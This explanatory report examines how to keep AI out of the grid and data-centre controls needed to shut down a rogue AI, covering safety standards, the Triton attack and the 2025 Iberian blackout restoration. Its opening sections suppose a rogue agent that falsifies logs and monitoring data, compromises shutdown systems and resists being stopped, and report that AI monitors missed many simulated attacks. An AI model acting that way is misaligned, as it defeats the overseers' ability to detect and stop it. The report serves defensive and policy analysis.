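# Keeping AI out of the controls needed for an emergency shutdown: proposals, rules and their enforcement

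## What a shutdown-critical control path is and where AI can enter it

An emergency shutdown of an AI system is an attempt to stop it by force, typically because it is causing harm and the company that runs it cannot or will not stop it in the ordinary way. People can revoke the system's passwords and access keys, switch off the model, close the data centre where it runs, or cut the site's network links or electricity. The physical measures depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control equipment such as breakers, valves and pumps. A shutdown order works only if the equipment that carries it out works, and AI may be running some of that equipment, because utilities and plant owners have begun to put AI into OT, often for routine tasks such as predicting when a generator will need repair.

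A shutdown-critical control path is the chain of people, communications, software and switches that must work for someone to stop, isolate or safely restart a system in an emergency. The path fails if a dispatcher does not answer the phone or a screen shows a closed breaker as open. Data centres have such paths, and so do other facilities. If an AI controller at a waterworks began adding too much chlorine, staff would need a way to take the controller out of service while keeping the water flowing.

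The risk from AI in the control path depends on which AI it is. An unrelated tool, such as a program that forecasts electricity demand, might make an ordinary error at a bad moment. The AI may also be the system that people are trying to stop. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, point out that a rogue agent might compromise the IT that would carry out a shutdown order, or supply false monitoring data so that nobody concludes anything is wrong. In an intermediate case, a control-room tool relies on a model that runs in the data centre about to lose power. Even if no AI is hostile, the tool would stop working just when the dispatcher most needs it.

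### From the official to the backup generator

Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, tunes it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a data centre. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while feeding the firm falsified logs. The original developer has no operational control over the tuned agent or its hardware, so it cannot switch either off. The white paper puts cutting the electricity last on its six-step ladder of responses and rates it "at best a weak backstop". It is still the most useful step to trace, because it involves nearly every kind of equipment at issue.

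A shutdown begins when an official believes that something is wrong, and AI already shapes that belief. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI uses an AI monitor to read its agents' reasoning and alert staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, and the company's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI. When it tested its monitor on 40 simulated attacks, 20 went undetected in every one of ten trials, and the monitor reliably caught only eight. The attacks were designed to be hard, so these results don't estimate everyday performance, but if a shutdown depends on an alert from such a monitor, a missed attack can prevent it from starting.

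The official also needs the legal authority to act. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut a data centre's electricity quickly, and that they would realistically have to go through the courts. They concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work if the agent can set itself up on other computers before the courts act. In the United Kingdom, an amendment covered in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, which the government has not endorsed, would let a minister order data centres to be switched off and require their operators to install the necessary equipment and practise using it.

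When a valid shutdown order reaches a grid control room, a dispatcher has to work out which breakers feed the site and how opening them will affect the grid. That effect can be large. On 22 July 2026, after a fault on a transmission line, data centres in northern Virginia abruptly moved about 3,800 MW of demand off the network of PJM, the largest US grid operator. Voltage and frequency jumped, and PJM's operators took nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within limits. A dispatcher therefore has good reason to consult a forecast before disconnecting a large site, and that forecast may come from a learned model. If the model wrongly predicts a voltage collapse, it can delay the shutdown even though it has no authority over the order.

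The dispatcher also works from alarms, which AI may sort or suppress. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with eight partner agencies, warns that false alarms can distract operators and that operators may miss safety-critical information because the AI missed it.

The dispatcher opens the breaker with supervisory software, usually known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which sends a command over the utility's communications network to the substation. An AI agent could issue that command itself or prepare it for a person to approve. Less obviously, AI could also enter through security software. CISA lists autonomous defence of operational technology (OT) and office networks among the uses of AI. Software trained to block unusual traffic could block a sudden command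 to open breakers that nobody has touched in years, because such a command looks much like an attack.

At the substation, a relay or terminal unit receives the command and trips the breaker. This equipment has long worked without machine learning. Wharton (2026) presented the July incident with the Virginia utility Dominion in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*. Dominion's preliminary timeline shows that the protection cleared the fault in two to three cycles of the 60 Hz supply, at most a twentieth of a second. The breakers then reclosed automatically to test whether the fault was gone, tripped again, and after further attempts locked open about 80 seconds after the start. Reclosing has to be configured to respond to faults and ignore a dispatcher's deliberate command, and engineers normally set it that way. AI could enter the substation inside a vendor's device when a utility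 replaces worn-out hardware. CISA notes that some modern controllers run small pre-trained models, and that some devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to function.

"The breaker" is also a simplification, because there can be more than one. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) reports that in a similar event in Virginia in July 2024, about 60 data-centre connection points across 25 to 30 substations each lost between 2 and 85 MW. Shutting down an AI system that runs at several sites would take several such orders, all arriving in time.

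Data-centre owners pay for backup power that keeps the servers running when the grid supply fails. Batteries carry the load while on-site generators start. In the 2024 event the data centres switched themselves to backup power, as NERC's *Incident Review* established from talks with their owners. (NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid.) The American Public Power Association reported that the customers' own protection, not utility equipment, disconnected all of the roughly 1,500 MW involved. Power Magazine describes the view from inside the building as "a clean success". Data centres also ran on backup power for several days after a substation fire in 2025, Gottlieb reports in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, citing Virginia's environment department.

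Existing emergency powers do not cover this last link, since their purpose is to protect the grid. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes a US order of October 2026 that allows large customers to be sent onto backup power. This reduces the load on the grid, but the computing continues. A PJM proposal may strengthen the backup further, because new sites of 50 MW or more would lose power first in a shortage unless they brought their own generation, which gives them a strong reason to build it (Tom's Hardware, *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*).

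So the order must also reach someone at the site who can stop the generators or keep them from starting. AI might be managing the building's power and cooling there, or be part of the generator controls. The site's operator might also be "unwilling, unreachable, or compromised", in the words of Colgan and colleagues.

### The layers of control and the kinds of automation

Engineers commonly sort industrial systems into layers with a scheme called the Purdue Model. The table below follows CISA's version and adds the data-centre example.

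| Layer | What it contains | In the example | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field devices (level 0) | Sensors, actuators | Breaker mechanism, voltage sensors | Supplying data to train models |
| Local controllers (level 1) | Programmable controllers, remote terminal units | Substation relay, generator controller | Small models that detect anomalies, balance load or maintain a safe state |
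| Local supervisory systems (level 2) | SCADA, operators' screens | The dispatcher's display and the command to open | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
| Site-wide systems (level 3) | Operations management, data archives | Load records, switching plans | Predicting maintenance, recommending actions |
| Business networks (levels 4 and 5) | Office IT | The message that carries the order, customer records | Language models and agents for workflow, threat detection |

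According to CISA, predictive models mostly belong to levels 0 to 3, and language models to levels 4 and 5. A language model in the office cannot open a breaker if the networks are properly separate, but a shutdown order may well start in the office, where a fault or an intruder can stop it before it reaches the lower levels.

The kind of software matters at least as much as the layer it sits in. Conventional automation follows rules that an engineer wrote, such as opening a breaker if the current exceeds a set value for a set time. People can read such a rule and test it against the cases it is meant to cover. Machine learning (ML) models instead fit their behaviour to data. A narrow ML model does one job, such as forecasting load, and may do it very well until conditions depart from its training data, as they are likely to in an emergency. A large language model is an ML model that produces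 text in answer to a prompt, usually with some randomness, so the same question may get different answers. It can also produce plausible falsehoods. An AI agent uses such models to choose and initiate actions. In the control room, a forecasting model can give the dispatcher a wrong number, a language model can misdescribe the whole situation, and an agent with the right permissions can open the breaker or close it again.

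The word "AI" does not reliably define these boundaries. CISA's guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and agents, but its broad definition of AI also covers rule-based control routines and some safety instrumented systems, which are the separate sensors, logic and actuators that bring a plant to a safe state when it crosses a limit. A law that used a definition that broad to ban AI from the shutdown path could ban the relay that opens the breaker, while a law that named only language models would allow other machine-learning models in that relay.

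### Exclusion, override and recovery

Proposals for keeping shutdown under human control tend to conflate three requirements, although an owner can meet any one of them and fail the other two. Exclusion means that no AI (in practice, no learned component) is in the control path. Override means that a person can take control from an automated system or stop it. Recovery means that the system can run and restart without its AI.

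Even with no AI in a control path, people may be unable to intervene or shut a system down. Nothing in the published account of the July 2026 event points to machine learning, and fixed protective settings are enough to explain it. Yet 2,970 MW left the grid within 24 seconds of the line's first opening, far too fast for a dispatcher to assess the situation and intervene. Similarly, a data centre's generators may start on simple logic, with no usable way for staff to prevent them, and keep a rogue agent running without any AI in the path. Exclusion is also hard to confirm. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point observes in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that AI is on phones and laptops and across physical networks, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down. An owner who wants to exclude AI has to do the same search.

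Even if the dispatcher has a manual command that always works, AI elsewhere in the control path can keep it from being used. If a learned filter has hidden the relevant alarm, or the agent has falsified the readings, the dispatcher is authorised to intervene but sees no reason to. Recovery may also depend on AI. Once the breaker opens and the site's demand disappears, someone must reduce generation and correct the voltage, as PJM's staff did in July. If the tool that normally advises on this ran in the data centre that has just lost power, the work falls to people who may not have done it unaided for years.

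Conversely, being able to recover without AI does not ensure that a shutdown order gets through. A utility might practise every year with its AI switched off and show that its staff can run the network by hand, and even manage a black start, which means restarting a dead grid from generators that need no outside electricity. The order would still not get through if an AI agent in the supervisory software withheld the command and the dispatcher had no way round it. Recovery by hand can also be slow. After the repeated faults of July 2024, backup systems at many data centres did not return to the grid automatically and staff had to switch them over manually, which took hours, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*.

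People disagree about which of these requirements, if any, the law should impose. Some would exclude AI from protective functions altogether, because they think the last line of defence should be simple enough to check. Others care less about where AI is used than about whether the owner can demonstrate that the system runs without it. Some would allow AI even in safety functions, provided that a person can override it. Defenders of the existing technology-neutral rules argue that AI needs no rule of its own, because these rules already require a reliable result whatever equipment produces it. Others would allow AI in the control path because they expect a grid that excludes it to fail more often.

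## The case for excluding AI from protective functions

Functional safety is the engineering of equipment that must act correctly to prevent an injury or a hazardous release, such as a system that closes a valve when the pressure climbs too high. A fault common to the layer that runs a plant and the layer that stops it can create a danger and disable the protection against it, so engineers in this field separated the two layers long before anyone proposed machine learning for either. The risk of a common fault is one reason to keep AI out of the protective layer. The other is that there is no accepted way to show that a complex learned model will act correctly in an emergency it has not encountered before.

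At the waterworks where an AI controller sets the chlorine dose, the owner could install a second chlorine analyser and wire it to a small logic unit that cuts the dosing pump's power when the reading exceeds a fixed limit. If the controller then adds too much chlorine, because its model is bad or an intruder has taken it over, the pump stops without anyone having to notice the problem or obtain an order. But this protection fails if both analysers draw their water through the same narrow pipe and the pipe clogs. Both then read low, so the controller adds more chlorine and the logic unit leaves the pump running. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables layers that were supposed to be independent.

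### Separating control from protection

The analyser, logic unit and pump switch make up a small safety instrumented system (SIS). Designers analyse the hazards and give each SIS function a safety integrity level (SIL) that reflects how much risk it has to remove (International Society of Automation [ISA], 2024). The level limits the average probability that the function fails when the plant needs it. The bands below apply to functions that a plant needs no more than once a year.

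| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

These levels come from IEC 61508, the general standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Equipment makers follow it, and committees adapt it to particular industries. IEC 61511 is the version for process plants such as refineries. Its main part is still the 2016 text, with a 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026).

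Both standards let an owner build the ordinary control system without meeting the safety requirements if it is separate from and independent of the protection. IEC 61511 requires enough separation that the control system cannot compromise the integrity of the SIS. An owner who merges the two must make the whole combined system meet the safety requirements. The two systems may share a device, but if its failure could both cause the danger and block the response, the owner must first show by analysis that the overall risk is acceptable. Housing the systems in separate cabinets does not guarantee that they are independent, as the clogged pipe shows.

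The owner must also assume that the control system will fail, and may not claim a rate below one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one every eleven years, however good the system's record. This rule suits anyone who wants to use AI in process control. A utility can run its dosing with a learned model that nobody has proved safe, as long as the protection does not depend on that model, because the safety case already allows for controller errors.

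### What a shared fault does to the accident rate

The value of independence shows up clearly in a simple calculation. Suppose the protective unit develops dangerous faults that nobody notices at a rate of one per million hours, and staff test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. A hidden fault may arise at any time between tests and then stays until the next one, so on average the unit has been exposed for half the interval. The average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is therefore the fault rate times the interval, divided by two:

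PFD ≈ 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044

That puts the unit in the SIL 2 band. If the plant needs the protection once every ten years, which is close to the lowest rate the standards let an owner assume, accidents happen at a rate of 0.1 × 0.0044, or about 0.00044 a year. That is about one accident every 2,300 years.

Now suppose that 5% of the demands come from a fault that also disables the protection. In those cases the protection always fails, and in the other 95% it fails with the same probability as before:

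Accident rate ≈ 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0044) ≈ 0.0054 a year

The accident rate is then about twelve times higher, at one accident in about 185 years, and the SIL 2 unit in effect performs in the SIL 1 band. Testing the unit every month would lower the rate only from 0.0054 to 0.0050 accidents a year, because a test of the unit on its own finds none of the shared faults. Even if only about one demand in 230 came from a shared fault, the accident rate would be double what it would be without shared faults.

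The 5% is only an illustration. An owner can rarely measure the true figure, because shared faults are uncommon and tend to be discovered in accidents. Engineers therefore try to remove the routes by which a fault could spread, such as a common power supply, network or maintenance computer. If both layers used machine learning, their training data could be another such route. Two models from different vendors may fail on the same unusual event because neither was trained on anything like it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report reproduced unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), advises designers who rely on diverse channels to consider varying the training data as well as the algorithms.

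The calculation also depends on a failure rate, which a learned model doesn't have in the sense that hardware does. An electronic component wears out or breaks at random, so engineers can count failures and estimate a rate. Software doesn't wear out, but it fails whenever an input exposes a flaw in its design, and it keeps failing on that input until someone changes it. Functional safety practice controls such flaws through the way people specify, write and test software, and machine learning disrupts those steps.

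### AI in the safety standards

The software part of IEC 61508, IEC 61508-3, contains tables that grade design techniques for each SIL, and one entry covers AI. According to the chip maker Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the 2010 edition does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and is neutral about it at SIL 1. The entry's full name is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it concerns AI as a way for software to cope with faults and doesn't cover every learned safety function. A designer may still use a technique graded "not recommended" by giving reasons that the safety assessor accepts. According to the same paper, another part of the standard accepts that AI can support supervision "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system".

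The chip maker's engineers attribute the reluctance to use AI in protective functions to complexity. They cite the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who said that a designer can make software so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones. A fixed chlorine limit is an example of the simple kind.

TR 5469 gives a fuller account of where AI might fit. It is guidance, written to help developers use AI in safety functions, and it imposes no requirements. ISO and IEC acknowledge in it that the mature functional-safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. They then sort AI technology into classes according to whether anyone can verify it:

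- Class I technology can go through the existing standards like any other software.
- Class II needs additional methods, but people can identify methods that would be enough.
- Class III has no known set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.

A second scale, the usage level, describes how close the AI is to the safety function. The table applies it to the waterworks.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the waterworks | Position for class III |
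|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, able to make its decisions | A neural network decides when to stop the pump | No known method |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, unable to make its decisions | A neural network checks the protective analyser for drift | No known method |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | An AI tool helps to write the trip logic | No known method |
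| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The AI controller changes how often the trip has to act | No known method |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A forecast of water demand runs on an isolated computer | Existing standards suffice |

Neural networks will more likely fall into class II or III, although the ordinary code libraries beneath them can be class I. Developers often cannot specify in advance what the model must recognise. TR 5469 gives the example of a system that must detect every pedestrian on a road, which would require defining every form a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair. Further training on everyday data can also make a model worse at handling the rare, extreme conditions that protective functions exist for. A plant that needs its protection once in ten years produces almost no examples for a model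 to learn from.

A model that keeps learning in service drifts away from the behaviour that people tested, so the table in TR 5469 allows learning in service only at level D.

These classifications support excluding the large neural networks that most people now think of as AI, but they do not support a blanket ban on machine learning. Engineers can sometimes extract and verify what a simple model has learned, and TR 5469 then allows them to treat the model as class I. For example, if a program derived the chlorine limit from ten years of records and an engineer checked the number, the trip would be no harder to verify than one with a limit chosen by hand.

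In other respects, excluding AI from the protective layer doesn't go far enough. A rule that covered only the software running in the trip would not apply to an AI tool that had written the trip's logic (level B) or to the AI controller (level C). If that controller failed dangerously once a year instead of once every ten years, accidents would be ten times as frequent, even with perfect separation between the controller and the protective layer. Plants that run machine-learning controllers above an intact safety system accept some of this risk and rely on the separate layer to limit it.

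Specialists have not agreed on how to close the gap for the harder models. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) says it is an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications. The European railway software standard, EN 50716, has an entry on AI and machine learning. The standard's committee is preparing an amendment that, according to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, would acknowledge AI's potential in areas that are not safety-critical and give examples.

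### The next editions

The entry in IEC 61508-3 may be dropped from the third edition. The voting draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), limits its material on AI to references to outside guidance, which on a literal reading leaves no place for the old entry. Voting on the final text closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), and the 2010 edition remains in force until then.

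The new edition of IEC 61508 will adopt the idea of classes. BSI, the British standards body, released a draft scope for its first part for comment. Under that scope, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification still in preparation. The scope clause does not mention class III. A note in the draft permits SILs for hardware that runs software of any class, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a controller with SIL 3 hardware while using it to run a neural network that nobody had shown to meet any SIL.

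TS 22440 matters more than the table entry for anyone who wants a lasting rule, because it will contain the requirements that TR 5469 lacks. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part as covering AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The specification was still a draft in June 2026, when the safety consultancy Reynolds & Moore advertised a briefing on it (*ISO/IEC TS 22440*, 2026). The comment period on the third part, which gives examples, had closed in April, according to ISO/IEC's project record. Once the specification is published, designers will have a recognised way to use some learned models, and "the standards exclude AI" will become a weaker argument.

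Kindermann (2025) heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, he writes that if he had to defend using AI in a safety function now, people would ask why he had taken the risk. At some point, he says, he might instead have to explain why he had not used AI that would have prevented an accident. He adds that some people think this moment will never come and others think it has already passed, at least for simpler applications.

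The clogged pipe example shows why he might be right. A learned model that compared the chlorine reading with the amount of chlorine pumped could detect a mismatch and stop the pump when the fixed trip did not. If it caught half of the shared faults, the accident rate in the example would fall from 0.0054 to about 0.0029 a year. The owner could wire the model so that it could trigger a trip but never prevent one, and the fixed trip would still work if the model failed. TR 5469 places such extra protection at level C if its failure is not critical to the accepted level of risk. The owner could not count the improvement from a class III model towards the required SIL.

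This arrangement is the best alternative to a strict exclusion, and engineers can accept it while still insisting that no learned component should be able to block the protection. Its drawback is that false alarms can cause unnecessary shutdowns. IEC 61508 terminology classes these as "safe failures", as Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* explains. The term is reasonable for a plant that loses a day's production, but misleading for a substation that feeds a hospital, where a shutdown could endanger patients.

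### Triton and the intelligent opponent

A 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia tested the case for separation. Intruders gained remote access to the engineering workstation that programmed the plant's Triconex safety controllers and used it to load malware, later named Triton. FireEye, the security firm that investigated, reported that some controllers found a mismatch between the code in their redundant processors and went into their safe state. This shut down the plant and prompted the owner to investigate.

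The safety controllers were separate from the ones that ran the process, and the attack worked without AI in either layer. On paper the plant had the independence that IEC 61511 requires, but intruders who had already entered its networks could reach a computer able to reprogram the safety controllers. Remote access by vendors can open the same kind of route. The episode gives some support to both sides, because separation failed, but a simple comparison inside the controllers, which the intruders had not managed to satisfy, stopped the plant before anyone was hurt.

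Triton also shows that the failure calculation assumes faults occur by chance. The 5% represented faults that happen to reach both layers. An intruder can disable the protection first and create the dangerous condition later, so that the protection fails on every demand they cause. If the protection is tested only once a year, they may have months to do this. A rogue AI agent trying to prevent its own shutdown would pose the same kind of threat. If it could reach the protective layer, the share of demands with disabled protection would approach 100%, and the calculated 0.0044 would no longer be a usable estimate of the risk.

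According to IEC (2026), the third edition of IEC 61508 contains no requirements on malicious action beyond the hazard and risk analysis, and refers readers to the IEC 62443 series for security. Under BSI's draft scope, designers must consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards, but the standard doesn't cover precautions against unauthorised people interfering with the safety system. A SIL certificate is therefore evidence about faults, and an owner who fears a rogue agent needs separate evidence of protection against intrusion. The third edition also tightens the rules on accidental sharing by adding requirements on common-cause failures to the hardware part, according to IEC's 2026 summary of that part.

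Engineers have responded to Triton mostly by making the separation physical. The most thorough measure is a hardwired trip, in which a pressure or level switch operates a valve or motor through wires and relays. It contains no program that an attacker could rewrite over a network, so the attacker would have to go to the site or find a way to make the switch respond to a false reading. A hardwired trip is less flexible than software, because a relay circuit can apply a fixed limit but cannot evaluate twenty readings together, and staff have to visit it to change or test it.

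A physical key switch is a cheaper way to protect programmable controllers. The controller accepts a new program only while the key is in the programming position. Staff are supposed to remove the key afterwards, but at the Saudi plant someone had left it in that position. FireEye advised owners to turn the key only for scheduled work and to keep safety workstations off other networks. Analysts who examined the malware also found that once the implant was in a controller's memory, it would carry out commands whatever the position of the key. A key that breaks the circuit needed for writing to the controller therefore gives better protection than one whose position the controller's software reads.

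Designers can also make equipment stop when it loses power. A companion to the ISO 13577 standards for industrial furnaces (text on nlfnorm.cz) requires protective sensors to be independent of the process controls and allows the safe state to be reached only by de-energising circuits. Cutting the wire therefore shuts the furnace down, so an opponent can cause a nuisance but cannot keep the furnace burning by cutting off the stop signal.

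The same design could apply to an emergency shutdown of AI. A stop circuit could run to a data centre's generators and batteries, so that they supply the servers only while the circuit is live. A person could then break the circuit by hand, with no software in between. Owners could reasonably object that a broken wire could stop every customer's work. Utilities have made the opposite choice for their breakers so that a loose connection doesn't black out a town. These breakers usually need current from a station battery to open.

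This choice reflects the main limit of the functional-safety argument, which works best where everyone agrees on a safe state and the equipment can reach it by stopping, as a furnace can. At the waterworks, stopping the chlorine pump ends the overdose, but untreated water soon reaches homes if the flow continues. A regional grid has no safe "off" state, because shutting it down causes a blackout that people then have to end. In such systems, an AI-free trip gains time, but someone must still run or restart the equipment without the controller that has just failed.

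## Black start as a model for restoring systems without AI

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control computers normally run on power from the grid. After a total blackout, they cannot restart by themselves. Grid operators therefore pay a few stations to maintain the ability to start without outside power, known as black start, and plan the rest of the recovery around them. A similar rule for AI could let people use it every day but require that they be able to restart their systems without it.

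An AI emergency could also require a black start. Abruptly disconnecting several large data centres might destabilise a region's grid. A utility that found a hostile agent in its control software might have to shut equipment down, remove the agent and then restart the equipment.

### How a dead grid restarts

Dispatchers first find out what has failed and open breakers to divide the dead network into sections. Without this division, the first generator to start would have to supply a whole region and would stall.

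A station that can start without power from the grid then does so. Hydroelectric stations suit this because opening their water gates takes little power, which a battery or small diesel generator can supply. Once the turbine is at speed, staff energise the station's busbar, the set of conductors that its lines connect to.

From there the dispatcher energises a route, line by line, to a larger station that needs outside power. The main danger is high voltage. A long line with almost no load produces reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields, and too much of it raises the voltage. A typical 400 kV line produces about 0.6 megavars per kilometre, so 150 km would produce about 90. A 100 MW hydro unit could not absorb that much, and its protection might trip. Planners therefore choose shorter or lower-voltage routes, or connect reactors, which are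 coils that absorb the excess.

The generator also needs customers, because many units run badly with no load. The dispatcher adds them in blocks, and each new block slows the generator until its governor lets in more water or steam. The initial fall in frequency is

Rate of fall = (normal frequency × size of block) ÷ (2 × inertia constant × generator rating)

The inertia constant is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machine could supply its rated output. For a 100 MW unit with a constant of three seconds on a 50 Hz grid, connecting a 10 MW block of load makes the frequency fall at 50 × 10 ÷ (2 × 3 × 100), or about 0.83 Hz per second. Without a governor response, it would drop by 1 Hz in 1.2 seconds, which is enough to endanger the restart. With a 5 MW block, the same drop would take twice as long. On an intact continental grid, neither block would noticeably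 change the frequency.

The dispatcher can also misjudge the size of a block. After hours without power, refrigerators and heaters all come on at once, so a district that drew 5 MW before the blackout may draw 10 MW when power returns. Rooftop solar panels cause the opposite error, because they reconnect automatically some minutes after the voltage recovers and push the frequency up.

As larger stations start, the energised area becomes an island, a part of the grid that runs disconnected from the rest. One station in each island controls the frequency and the others follow it. Dispatchers later join neighbouring islands by closing a breaker between them. The two sides must first match in voltage, frequency and phase, which is the point each has reached in its cycle. If the frequencies differ by 0.1 Hz, the phase difference changes by 36 degrees every second. Closing the breaker at the wrong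 moment can damage generators and black out both islands.

| Step | What people need to know | Whom they need to reach | Where learned software could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the first unit | Water or fuel level, battery charge, state of the busbar | The station's staff | Spotting worn parts beforehand |
| Energise a route | Breaker positions, voltage along the route | Each substation on the route, the next station | Proposing a route when the planned one is damaged |
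| Add load | Frequency, size of the next block, likely solar output | The station, the local distribution company | Forecasting what the block will draw and how much solar will return |
| Run an island | Frequency, voltage, spare capacity of each unit | The station controlling frequency, the other stations | Advising how to share the load |
| Join two islands | Voltage, frequency and phase on both sides | The controlling station in each island, the substation | Little; a relay with fixed rules compares the two sides |

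No step in a black start needs machine learning. A forecast would help most when the dispatcher adds load, and working without one mainly slows the restoration. If uncertainty led the dispatcher to add load in 5 MW blocks instead of 10 MW ones, and each block took five minutes to settle, the first 60 MW would take an hour instead of half an hour. But every step requires measurements and a way to reach people at other sites, and the equipment that provides these may now contain AI.

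### The rules behind the procedure

In North America, NERC's restoration standards depend on a definition of the self-starting unit. FERC's *System Restoration Reliability Standards* (2010), a proposal by the US federal energy regulator, gives part of that definition, which is that the unit must be able to energise a busbar while cut off from the rest of the system. NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, known as EOP-005-3, requires each transmission operator to develop and implement a restoration plan, which must be approved by a reliability coordinator, the body that oversees the grid across several utilities. The standard also covers tests of the self-starting units and training for the people who would carry out the plan, and it applies to generator operators and any distribution company named in the plan. A companion standard, EOP-006-3, covers coordination between neighbouring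 plans, since a utility that has restored its own area can still cause a second collapse if it reconnects incorrectly to the next one.

The European Union's emergency and restoration code, Regulation 2017/2196, requires transmission operators to have restoration plans. They may rebuild from the bottom up, with their own self-starting stations, or from the top down, with power from a neighbouring grid. The code also allows market suspension. The Spanish operators suspended the electricity market under Article 35 after the 2025 blackout, according to *Criterios liquidación 28 y 29 de abril*, a document from CNMC, Spain's competition and energy regulator. Suspension lets dispatchers choose stations by their usefulness to the restart, regardless of market price.

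Great Britain regulates the result more directly, through an Electricity System Restoration Standard that sets how much demand the national system operator must be able to restore and how quickly. Such a target is hard to meet with paperwork alone, because a plan can rely on tested generators and still fail if the full restoration sequence takes too long.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The mainland grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, after a rapid rise in voltage made generators disconnect in a cascade. Operators restored the grid using black-start stations inside the two countries and power from France and Morocco. A panel of 49 experts investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, which published their final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* gives the background, and Power Magazine's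 *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the panel's findings.

The table combines times from Power Magazine, the encyclopedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Power Peak Digest and a statement by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025).

| Time | After the collapse | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:44 | 11 minutes | The first 400 kV line between France and Spain is live again |
| 13:04 | 31 minutes | The link between Morocco and Spain is live again |
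| By 13:30 | Under an hour | Spanish hydro stations begin their black-start procedures |
| 15:30 | 3 hours | Eight black-start islands are running in Spain |
| 16:11 | 3 hours 38 minutes | A black-start station in Portugal starts |
| 17:26 | 4 hours 53 minutes | A second Portuguese station starts |
| 18:36 | 6 hours | A line from Spain reconnects Portugal to the continental grid |
| 00:22 | 11 hours 49 minutes | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
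| 04:00 | 15 hours 27 minutes | All of Spain's transmission substations are live |
| 07:00 | 18 hours 27 minutes | Spain has restored 99.95% of demand |

That is a fast recovery for a blackout of this size, but a good part of the planned black start did not work. Attempts to restore the grid from the bottom up failed in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalucía, and operators had to re-energise those regions from neighbouring zones. Some self-starting units were hard to start. Some islands were hard to keep stable because they contained renewable generation that nobody could control, and operators could not monitor much of the small-scale generation.

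On the day of the blackout, ENTSO-E's *Grid incident in the power systems of Spain and Portugal* (2025) credited the links to France and Morocco, along with hydro stations, with helping to bring back the first areas. But ENTSO-E's chair, Damian Cortinas, told Reuters that doubling the interconnection capacity would not have sped up the recovery, as The Sun (Malaysia) reported. If he is right, the delays arose mostly inside the two countries.

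Restoration was delayed partly because voice systems failed at distribution companies and generators, although the transmission operators' own systems kept working. A dispatcher could be ready to add a block of load but unable to reach the company that had to connect it. The panel recommended that grid operators and key generators have at least 24 hours of voice communication and telemetry that do not depend on public networks.

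Spain's regulator, CNMC, examined the restoration separately and inspected nine hydro stations and a distribution company. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports that CNMC judged the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had ever tested the process in full. Earlier tests had only started units without load, which shows that a unit can turn and energise a busbar but not that it can hold its frequency when the first 10 MW of load is connected. During the restoration, some stations in the plans were unavailable or ran unstably, and operators had to use others. The inspectors also found outdated plans and interruptions in remote control, and CNMC called for joint tests that simulate a loss of communications.

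The panel similarly recommends realistic tests of black start and island running every three years, with different generator settings and real loads such as pumps or batteries. It also recommends joint training for transmission operators, distributors and major users at the same interval. Digital Substation adds that the tests should be run after significant changes to voltage regulators or protection. These recommendations are voluntary unless national authorities adopt them.

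Power Magazine's account of the restoration mentions no learned software, either as a help or an obstacle. It does show that manual control is not always a safe fallback. Spanish operators switched the reactors that absorb excess voltage by hand, and the voltage rose faster than they could act. The panel recommended automating the switching. Conventional automation can do this, because the rule is about as simple as the chlorine limit at the waterworks.

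### What carries over to AI

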